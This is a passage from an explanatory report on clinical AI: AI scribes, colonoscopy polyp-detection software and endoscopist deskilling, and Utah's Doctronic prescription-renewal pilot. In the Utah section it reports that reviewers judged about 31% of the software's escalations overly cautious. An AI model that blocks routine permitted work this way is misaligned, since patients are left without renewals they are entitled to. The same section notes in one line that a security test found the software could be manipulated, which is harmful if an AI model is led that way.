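A clinician who uses a scribe edits the note instead of writing it, but remains responsible for what it says. Unlike the eye-screening program's result, a scribe's draft becomes the doctor's own statement once the doctor signs it. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, points out that every note carries the physician's signature and that lawyers, auditors and patients are starting to read these notes closely. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that scribes' mistakes can be hard to detect.

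Careful checking uses up some of the time the scribe saves. Clinicians who sign without reading save the most time, so a trial that measured only minutes would make skipped checks look like a benefit. The risk of automation bias probably grows as drafts improve, because a doctor who has found nothing wrong in fifty notes has little reason to read the next one closely. John Mafi, the UCLA trial's senior author, said the technology "requires active physician oversight, not passive acceptance".

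*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study in which AI scribe use was associated with modestly less documentation time but longer notes. Longer notes give the next clinician more to read, and studies that time only the note's author don't measure this extra reading time.

Trainees may also lose practice, because writing a note is one way they learn to organise a case. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, the 37 trainee doctors who received a scribe spent 94 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, by far the largest saving of any group. The group was small, but it is reasonable to ask whether these trainees will be able to write a good note unaided.

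The biggest gap in the evidence concerns safety. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue in *AI Scribes* that clinics adopted the software well before anyone had strong evidence that it was safe, and call for studies that compare patients' outcomes under AI scribes and other ways of taking notes. The UCLA trial recorded one mild adverse event, which is reassuring, but two months is too short to see what happens when a later doctor relies on a mistake in the record.

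### Human scribes

Before the software, some doctors had a human scribe who sat in the room or listened remotely and wrote the note. Human scribes also reduce the time doctors spend in the record, but they are expensive and hard to recruit in large numbers.

The software has already replaced many remote scribes at UW Health, the Wisconsin system that ran the trial. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of providers using a remote scribe fell from 250 to 35, and that costs fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each provider who stopped using one. The health system used the savings to fund a $2 million budget reduction. Afshar and Baumann do not say how many scribes lost their jobs, or whether the $4.4 million is net of the software's price.

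Automating the visit note is a much clearer case of replacement than anything in radiology. Writing notes is nearly all of a scribe's job and a doctor needs only one per visit, whereas reading images is only part of a radiologist's job and the number of scans keeps growing. Advice to improve the workflow without replacing staff protects doctors here but not scribes, because the health system saves money by replacing scribes.

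Some scribes may stay on as editors. A Massachusetts health system paired AI drafts with a remote human scribe, and I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) reports that the system's primary care clinicians did less after-hours work and finished notes sooner. A scribe who checks the draft could catch errors that a hurried doctor would miss. But a clinic would have to pay for both the software and the scribe, and it would need a trial comparing the pair with the software alone to know whether the scribe was worth the wage.

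## Finding polyps during colonoscopy: better detection and loss of skill

Endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, each have a polyp detection rate, and researchers can check whether it falls when the software is off. Doctors who let software draft their notes may get worse at writing them, but hospitals have no routine way to measure that loss.

In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist guides a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the tube. The aim is to find and remove polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it.

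This is assistive use. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to pay for, says the software cannot replace the endoscopist's review (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps*, 2026). It can mark only what the camera shows, so the endoscopist still has to bring the whole lining into view.

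### The adenoma detection rate

Most bowel cancers grow from a type of polyp called an adenoma. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate:

ADR = colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma / all colonoscopies

Sensitivity would be a better measure, but a clinic cannot calculate it without knowing how many adenomas it missed. Clinics can easily measure the share of patients in whom a laboratory confirmed an adenoma. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Differentiation of Colon Polyps* reports that this rate varies from 7% to 53% between endoscopists, and that a higher rate is associated with fewer later bowel cancers and fewer deaths from them.

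The adenoma detection rate counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with five large ones. Clinical experts advising NICE noted that the link between higher detection rates and fewer cancers was observed before the software was in use. Endoscopists with high rates probably had better technique and saw more of the bowel. Software raises the rate without improving technique, so the same increase may prevent fewer cancers.

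### More adenomas, mostly small ones

*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, summarises a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. The detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. In six trials where patients had two examinations, the first missed 16% of adenomas with the software and 35% without it.

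Few of the extra lesions found were advanced, the kind most likely to become cancer. Endoscopists found advanced lesions in 12.7% of patients with the software and 11.5% without it, and harmless polyps in 34.0% with it and 28.8% without. For every 100 patients, endoscopists using the software found adenomas in about eight more, advanced lesions in about one more and harmless polyps, which they may remove for no benefit, in about five more.

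Newer analyses also found an overall gain in detection. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026) pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients, and the three products with the best evidence raised the detection rate by 15% to 26% in relative terms. The benefit for advanced lesions is less certain. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy* cites another analysis of 48 trials that found no significant gain in detecting advanced adenomas for any product. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, found no data on later cancers or deaths.

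The gain often shrinks among experienced endoscopists in ordinary practice. Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024) found no significant increase in the detection rate in a randomised trial at university and other hospitals (*A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*). In Taiwan, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested the software where detection was already high (*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*). Colonoscopy with the software was non-inferior to colonoscopy without it, and detection rose significantly only in patients with a positive stool test, mainly from the smallest adenomas.

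Some results from routine use are better. At a rural American centre, the combined detection rate of three doctors who were not bowel specialists rose from 30.1% to 35.8% after the centre introduced computer-aided detection software, according to *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection*.

Fatigue may explain part of the variation. In Montreal, endoscopists using the software found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day but 39.9% of later ones. Without the software, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* suggests that repeated alerts tire endoscopists. If so, the software's benefit could disappear by the afternoon on a busy day.

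### Three panels and one body of evidence

In spring 2025, three expert panels disagreed about whether to recommend the software. An international panel convened by The BMJ suggested not using it routinely (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*). The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy voted 13 to 6 to suggest using it. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation (AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*).

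The panels did not have different evidence. The American review was a joint project with The BMJ's, as The Hospitalist (2025) reports, and the European panel used The BMJ's evidence tables. Because no trial had followed patients long enough to count cancers, a computer model estimated what would happen to 10,000 people over ten years:

| Outcome per 10,000 people | Without software | With software |
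|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 |

On these figures, about 58 more people would need follow-up colonoscopies for each cancer prevented, and more than 300 for each death prevented. The cancer estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 35 fewer cases to 17 more.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what patients want, and The BMJ's panel found no studies that had asked them about this software. It inferred that most well-informed patients would decline it, whereas the European panel inferred that most would accept it because they had already agreed to a colonoscopy. The European panel consisted of endoscopy specialists, while The BMJ's included three patients and seven experts in research methods, which may have influenced how each weighed the burden of follow-up. The European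 advice covers only screening and the follow-up of earlier polyps, whereas The BMJ's also covers patients with symptoms. The American panel considered the evidence on cancer too weak to support any recommendation.

NICE took a fourth position in March 2026, allowing English hospitals to use six products for four years while the companies collect better evidence, including on cancers diagnosed later. NICE's analysts estimated that each product has about a 50% chance of being cost-effective.

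### The Polish study

When the first three panels issued their advice in spring 2025, no published study had used patient data to test how regular use of the software affects endoscopists' performance without it. That August, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published what they believe was the first such study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They examined four Polish centres that introduced the software in November and December 2021 for a trial called ACCEPT. From then on, the equipment switched the software on automatically on some days and off on others.

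The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded screening examinations and the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while staff got used to the software. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

The detection rate without the software fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The later figures for each centre below are the study's totals minus the earlier counts.

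| Centre | Before the software | After, with the software off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) |
| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell at every centre, but most of the drop came from the two that had started highest. Endoscopists there may have had more skill to lose. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the drop could also be partly statistical, because an unusually high rate tends to fall back towards the average by itself.

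The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, and endoscopists found eight cancers after the introduction of AI compared with six before. Any loss of skill seems to have affected mainly the less dangerous adenomas, although the study was too small to rule out missed advanced ones.

### Other explanations for the fall

A heavier workload is the most serious alternative explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Endoscopists with more patients may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection time.

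The patients examined later were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The adjustment covered both age and sex, although it grouped age only as under 60 or 60 and over. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

The results with the software on provide a useful check, because a change in patients or workload would affect those examinations too. The endoscopists had earlier achieved a detection rate of 28.4% without the software. An earlier trial of the same product found a relative gain of about 20%, so with unchanged patients and skills, their rate with the software should have been about 34%. In the later period it was 25.3%, lower even than their earlier rate without the software, although this difference was not statistically significant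 after adjustment. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without the software, which fits a change in patients or workload at least as well as a loss of skill.

Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently. They suggest that using the software makes endoscopists less attentive without it, and that many randomised trials therefore compared the software with an artificially weak control group. Some of the benefit measured in those trials would then come from the control group performing worse. They also cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the software was on. Reduced attention is more plausible than lost ability, since doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like.

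A trial could separate these explanations by randomising endoscopists instead of days. In ACCEPT every endoscopist used the software, so there was no comparison group without it. In the new trial, half the endoscopists would work with the software for several months and half without it, and then all would examine similar patients unaided. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group, and more to allow for differences between endoscopists.

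Budzyń and colleagues call for crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works with and without AI in random order. These trials need fewer participants, but a loss of skill in the first period could carry over into the second and hide part of the effect.

### Later studies

In June 2026 a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), reported no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

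| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate. But for the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval extends to 24% lower odds, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial cannot rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. It also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss.

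The two studies measured slightly different things. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once endoscopists stop using the software. A temporary loss would be consistent with a lapse of attention, but it would still matter for hospitals that use the software most days and occasionally have to work without it.

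Pedersen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady over three years of use, but growing experience over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. NAIAD, a large British study, also measured detection before the software was introduced and after it was withdrawn. NICE's committee declined to draw conclusions about skill from it because the mix of patients might have changed. The evidence so far shows that a loss of skill is possible but does not establish that the software causes one.

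### The clinician as a safeguard

Keeping a clinician in charge protects patients only if that clinician can still do the task without the software. In colonoscopy, the endoscopist has to notice polyps the software misses and work alone if it breaks down. A decline in skill could make examinations worse even with the software on, because the endoscopist also controls the camera. Less careful inspection would leave parts of the bowel off the screen, where the software cannot detect polyps.

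Losing the unaided skill might not matter if software were always available and more reliable than people, much as few drivers now need to read a paper map. That argument is stronger for a task that software can complete by itself, such as grading a retinal photograph, but it does not suit a product that hospitals are allowed to use only as an aid. A hospital that relies on endoscopists to catch the software's mistakes should keep measuring how well they perform without it.

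### Remedies and training

Scheduling regular sessions without the software may not be enough to prevent loss of skill. In the Polish study, endoscopists did 47% of their later diagnostic colonoscopies unaided, so if the software caused the fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Feedback might help more. A department could report each endoscopist's detection rate separately for days with and without the software, which would reveal a widening gap.

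Budzyń and colleagues propose studying both software that explains its output and "cognitive forcing", techniques that make clinicians think for themselves before accepting advice. Cognitive forcing is hard to apply to live video because a polyp may leave the screen before the endoscopist has formed a judgement. The European endoscopy society has published a curriculum for using AI safely. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested a remedy, and Mori told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

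New endoscopists are a harder case because they benefit most from the software in some studies but have not yet learned to work without it. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees and early-career endoscopists priority access. In their trial, however, the inexperienced group's gain did not clearly last after the software was removed. By then, these endoscopists had an average of 17 more months of experience, but their adjusted polyp detection rate was about the same as at the start. The trial had no group that trained without the software, so it cannot show whether they would have improved without it.

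Evidence from another field supports the concern. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. In both coding and colonoscopy, good assisted work can hide how little a beginner has learned, although the two tasks are very different.

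Training programmes could require trainees to reach a set detection rate without the software before using it. Until then, their patients might lose some of the software's benefit, unless a supervisor watched its output on a separate screen and pointed out anything the trainee had missed. A trial could compare this arrangement with using the software from the first day, and test both groups without it at the end of training.

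## Renewing prescriptions in Utah: from physician review to automatic approval

A pilot in Utah is meant to end with software renewing prescriptions without a clinician seeing most of the requests, whereas in colonoscopy the software only marks a possible polyp and the endoscopist decides what to do. In Utah, a patient asks for more of a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed, and the software either renews it or passes the request to a physician. These two outputs are well defined, but the input may be incomplete, because the right decision can depend on a blood test or diagnosis that the software never receives.

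The software comes from Doctronic, which also runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The pilot began in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

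### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the steps for renewing a prescription. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension. The patient first proves their identity through an outside verification company, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the name and reads the drug and dose. It also queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.

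The software asks the patient what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether they have had the blood tests that the drug calls for. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then applies clinical guidelines and either sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a physician. The software cannot start a new medicine or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

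The list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as birth control. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. Patients pay $4 for a renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

The agreement has three phases of physician review:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
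- For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The first phase has since grown, and Nonalgorithmic reports that physicians now review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, phase one covers up to 2,250 requests. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that the pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, after seven months. The early results therefore describe assistive use, even though the state and the company present the pilot as a test of autonomous AI.

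### The laws Utah set aside

American law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 Utah's legislature gave the new Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy the power to waive state rules temporarily for companies testing AI. For Doctronic's renewals, the state agreed not to enforce several of them:

- the ban on unlicensed practice
- some of the rules on prescribing by telehealth
- professional conduct rules for a clinician whose name is on the prescription but who has no contact with the patient
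- the duty of a telehealth provider to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient

Under the agreement, federal law still applies and patients keep their right to sue. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The FDA could still do so, and a state waiver would not protect the company if it did. The maker of the eye-screening program, by contrast, obtained FDA authorisation after a trial that compared the program with a reference standard.

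### The first results

In May 2026 the state published data from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and reviewers called 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

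These percentages have different denominators. As shares of all requests, they become:

| Software's decision | Physicians' view | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 65.5% |
| Renew | First did not, second did | 4.3% |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 2.2% |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 8.7% |

The shares in the last two rows are based on the assumption that every escalation was for a clinical reason. If some escalations happened because the patient asked for a doctor, both shares would be a little smaller.

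The software and the first physician gave the same answer for about 85% of requests (65.5% plus 19.3%). The physicians thought about 74% of requests were suitable for renewal, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with them that often. The software clearly does better, but 85% is less impressive than the 91% in the headlines, which covers only the requests the software approved.

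The most important measure for autonomous use is sensitivity, the share of requests needing a physician that the software escalates. The first physician judged that 25.8% of requests needed more attention, and the software escalated 19.3%, so its sensitivity was about 75%. If a second physician's approval overrides the first physician's judgement, sensitivity rises to 90%. In phase three, most of the requests the software missed would go straight to the pharmacy.

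Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that reviewers thought it had escalated unnecessarily. If the change affected only those cases, physicians would see about 19% of requests instead of 28%. But a looser rule would probably also approve some requests that need a physician, a problem that also occurred with lower thresholds for chest X-rays.

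### Counting either reviewer

The 97% figure depends on the rule for combining two physicians' opinions. Suppose each physician independently rejects 9% of renewals. Then 99.2% of renewals would have approval from at least one physician (1 − 0.09²), but only 82.8% would have approval from both (0.91²). The choice of rule can therefore change the result by 16 points.

In the pilot, the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had not approved. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. To treat both kinds of error equally, a second physician would also have to review a sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

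The second physicians agreed with about a third of the first physicians' objections (3 of every 9). If the objections had been random, they would have coincided only 9% of the time. Some of the requests therefore probably had real problems that two physicians could recognise independently, unless the second physicians simply deferred to the first.

All the reviewers, however conscientious, worked for Doctronic, which had an interest in a high agreement rate. Physicians who start from a completed interview and a recommendation may also be slow to reject the recommendation, much as cardiologists tended to leave a plausible heart tracing unchanged.

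The results contain no patient outcomes. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, said after about three months that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But a physician had approved every renewal, so the record shows how safe the software and physician are together. The page also said the state had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, more languages and more thorough medical histories.

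### Do physicians agree with each other more often?

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, states that reviewers agree with the software "as often as they agree with each other". This is a sensible benchmark for a task without a definitive right answer, because if two doctors agree on only 90% of renewals, nobody can expect software to agree with either of them on 99%.

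However, the five-month data cannot confirm the claim, because second physicians saw only the disputed renewals. Let *a* be the share of the undisputed renewals that a second physician would also have approved. Among the renewals the software recommended, the two physicians' agreement with each other would be:

agreement = 0.91 × *a* + 0.03

The 0.03 comes from the renewals that both rejected. If *a* is about 0.97, physicians agree with each other 91% of the time, as often as the first physicians agreed with the software. If *a* is higher, meaning that second physicians would have approved more than 97% of the undisputed renewals, physicians agree with each other more often than with the software, and the state's claim is wrong. The outside evaluators could settle this cheaply by sending a random sample of renewals to two physicians who do not know the software's answer.

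An agreement rate also depends on what counts as agreement. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits, co-written by both of its founders. The software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, but its treatment plan "aligned" with the clinician's in 99.2%. When experts reviewed the visits where the diagnoses differed, they preferred the software's diagnosis in 36.1% of them. A disagreement is therefore not always the software's mistake, and a high agreement rate may partly reflect a loose definition.

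A more basic problem is that the software and the physician can agree because they lack the same information. Suppose a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since her last renewal of metformin, a diabetes drug that the kidneys remove from the body. If the only evidence is a blood test at another clinic, and she does not know the result, both the software and the physician may approve the renewal, and the pilot would record this as an agreement.

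### What the software cannot see

In May 2026 the state examined whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' full health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) contrasts full health records with Surescripts, which it calls "a fill record" rather than "a clinical narrative". A fill record shows that a pharmacy supplied a drug, while a full health record may also show falling blood pressure, a new pregnancy, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

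The interview can recover some of this information, but only if the patient knows and mentions it. An article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, notes that public documents do not show that the software has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." This limits the value of the escalation rules, because the patients with the most serious hidden problems may give unremarkable answers.

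The state responds that ordinary renewals are often based on little information too. Many clinics put renewal requests in a queue, where a covering clinician may approve them without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew medicines for patients whose earlier records they lack. Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, using only the pharmacy's own record. According to the memorandum, requiring full records would hold the software to a higher standard than several existing services meet.

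That is a fair argument, since an automated task should be compared with current practice, not with an ideal doctor. But the memorandum also acknowledges that there is little national data on how carefully clinicians check each renewal, and the pilot does not measure it. The emergency refill is also a weak comparison, because it covers one 30-day supply or the amount last dispensed, while Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days more than once.

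The Office acknowledges other differences. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Doctronic renews medicines for chronic illnesses, where a long record matters most because the question is whether a drug that used to suit the patient still does.

The Office considered three policies. The first and strictest would let Doctronic renew a medicine only after retrieving the patient's record or holding a free video visit. The second would require it to recommend one of these steps and record the reason if the patient refused. The third would change nothing. The Office recommended the second because it thought the strict rule would add only a little safety, the software would have about as much information as several existing renewal services, and the pilot would produce useful data. It also noted that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care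 provider, and warned that a strict rule might shut out the people the pilot could help most.

The strict rule would probably have excluded fewer patients than that figure suggests. A patient without a doctor could still have qualified through the free video visit, so the rule would have excluded only those who refused the visit or could not manage it.

The Office expects little extra safety from full records because the list already excludes the drugs that depend most on recent clinical data, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This contradicts its own memorandum, which describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, liver tests as relevant to statins, and thyroid tests as useful information in a full record. Metformin, five statins and the thyroid drug levothyroxine are all on the list. In the same memorandum, the Office proposes that patients taking blood thinners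 should have current laboratory results on file before Doctronic releases a renewal.

### New limits on drugs and liability

The memorandum proposes new conditions for the riskier drugs:

- Flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, should come off the list, and by the same reasoning so should other drugs of its kind.
- For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the software should ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and interacting medicines before each renewal. Any "yes" should go to a physician. The first supply should last 30 days, with a physician visit at about day 90 and physician review twice a year after that.
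- The software should never renew a short, tapering course of steroids, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal and see a physician at day 90.

These are sensible precautions, but each one reduces the work the software can take over. A patient on a blood thinner would need a laboratory test and regular contact with a physician, who could renew the prescription at the same time. According to the state's slides to the Board, one drug has been removed from the list, and the process for certain others and the requirements on health records have changed.

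The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that using the service created a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months for the cap to exceed $200. The memorandum proposes deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

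It is unclear how much has changed for patients. The state's slides list updated terms that clarify liability, but the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, published at the end of August, still describes terms that deny a doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. The article also notes that responsibility for a wrong renewal could fall on the developer, the physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy or the patient. With a human prescriber, a patient knows whom to complain about and which board can discipline them.

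### Physicians' objections and the state's replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, because otherwise people may spend months or years on a medicine that no longer suits them.

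The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the Board's role was advisory, and that a licensed physician was approving every renewal. They promised that phase two would begin only after the software had proved consistently safe, and invited the Board to examine the data.

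Physician approval answers the Board's objection only for phase one. The Board was mainly worried about renewals without a physician, and the pilot is designed to reach that stage. The state's offer to share data is a better answer, though it came after launch. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the five-member board overseeing the programme consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. The state has since set up a joint working group with the Medical Licensing Board.

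The Board's position also has a weakness. If clinics often renew medicines from a queue, many patients do not get the reassessment that the Board describes, and stopping the pilot would not give it to them. Some would run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. But Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the Board, told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. A renewal request gives the clinic a reason to bring such patients in.

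The American College of Physicians (2026), a professional body for internal medicine specialists, made a similar point in a June letter to the Board, describing a refill as a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. It also argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the software is safe to use independently. The early results support that argument because every figure in them comes from physicians judging information the software had collected.

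Doctronic's renewals can also bypass the patient's usual doctor. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company does not notify that doctor and leaves patients to do so, although the renewal appears in the Surescripts history. The doctor has one less request to handle but may lose track of a patient who needed a visit. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of the company, said it encourages patients to maintain their relationship with their doctor.

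Writing year-long prescriptions is a simpler way to reduce this work. Doctronic's proposal cites an American Medical Association article on how physicians can save two hours a day by doing this. For a stable patient on a low-risk drug, a year-long prescription removes most renewals without any software, and the patient's own doctor decides when the next check is due. It doesn't help people who have no doctor, and they are the strongest reason for running the pilot.

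### Checking the company's figures

Newer figures suggest that the software completes far fewer renewals than the 72% in the early data implies. State data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and summarised by Nonalgorithmic show 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. The 72% presumably covers only requests that reached a decision. If most people drop out earlier, because they fail an identity check or want a drug that is not on the list, the pilot improves access less than it appears to.

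In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. That is just over 2% if the reviewed renewals are the roughly 600 that the AI completed. The state had earlier described the risk in cases of disagreement as generally mild, but that assessment used Doctronic's own analysis.

The company also reports no adverse events. Zero events in 600 renewals is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 200, even if every patient who came to harm told the company. Physicians were also supposed to stop the most dangerous renewals before they could cause harm.

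The state has begun an independent evaluation, with ten volunteer clinicians checking the company's data. This should reduce the conflict of interest, but if the clinicians see only the information the software collected, they will miss whatever it failed to collect. A better test would give them each patient's full health record and ask whether it changes their answer. According to the state's page on the pilot, an outside security test found that people who tried to manipulate the software might succeed. The Office considers harm to ordinary users unlikely and says hard limits prevent the release of controlled drugs.

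Sampling in phase three would need many more renewals to be a useful check. With fewer than 70 completed renewals a month, a sample of 5% to 10% is between three and seven cases. Even with 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample is 50 cases. If 3% of renewals were unacceptable, a sample of that size would include none of them about one month in five (0.97⁵⁰ = 0.22).

Doctronic's agreement also sets no minimum for how often physicians must agree with its software before it moves to the next phase. Utah's later pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, requires physicians to agree with the software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Neither of Doctronic's rates, 91% and 97%, would have met the first requirement. Doctronic's list of medicines also includes antidepressants, so the state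 applies a stricter standard to Legion than to Doctronic for similar work.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots, two of which go beyond renewal. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a program from Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams and gels to adults who have not had them before. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 500 daily after the software has issued them, and then checks a weekly sample. August AI will handle routine refills, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for women. These last two pilots had not begun by early October.

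When software renews a prescription, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has taken it. The software only has to check whether anything has changed, though it can repeat the clinician's mistake. For a first prescription, the software has to diagnose the patient and choose a treatment without a record of how that patient responds to it, and it can introduce new mistakes in doing so.

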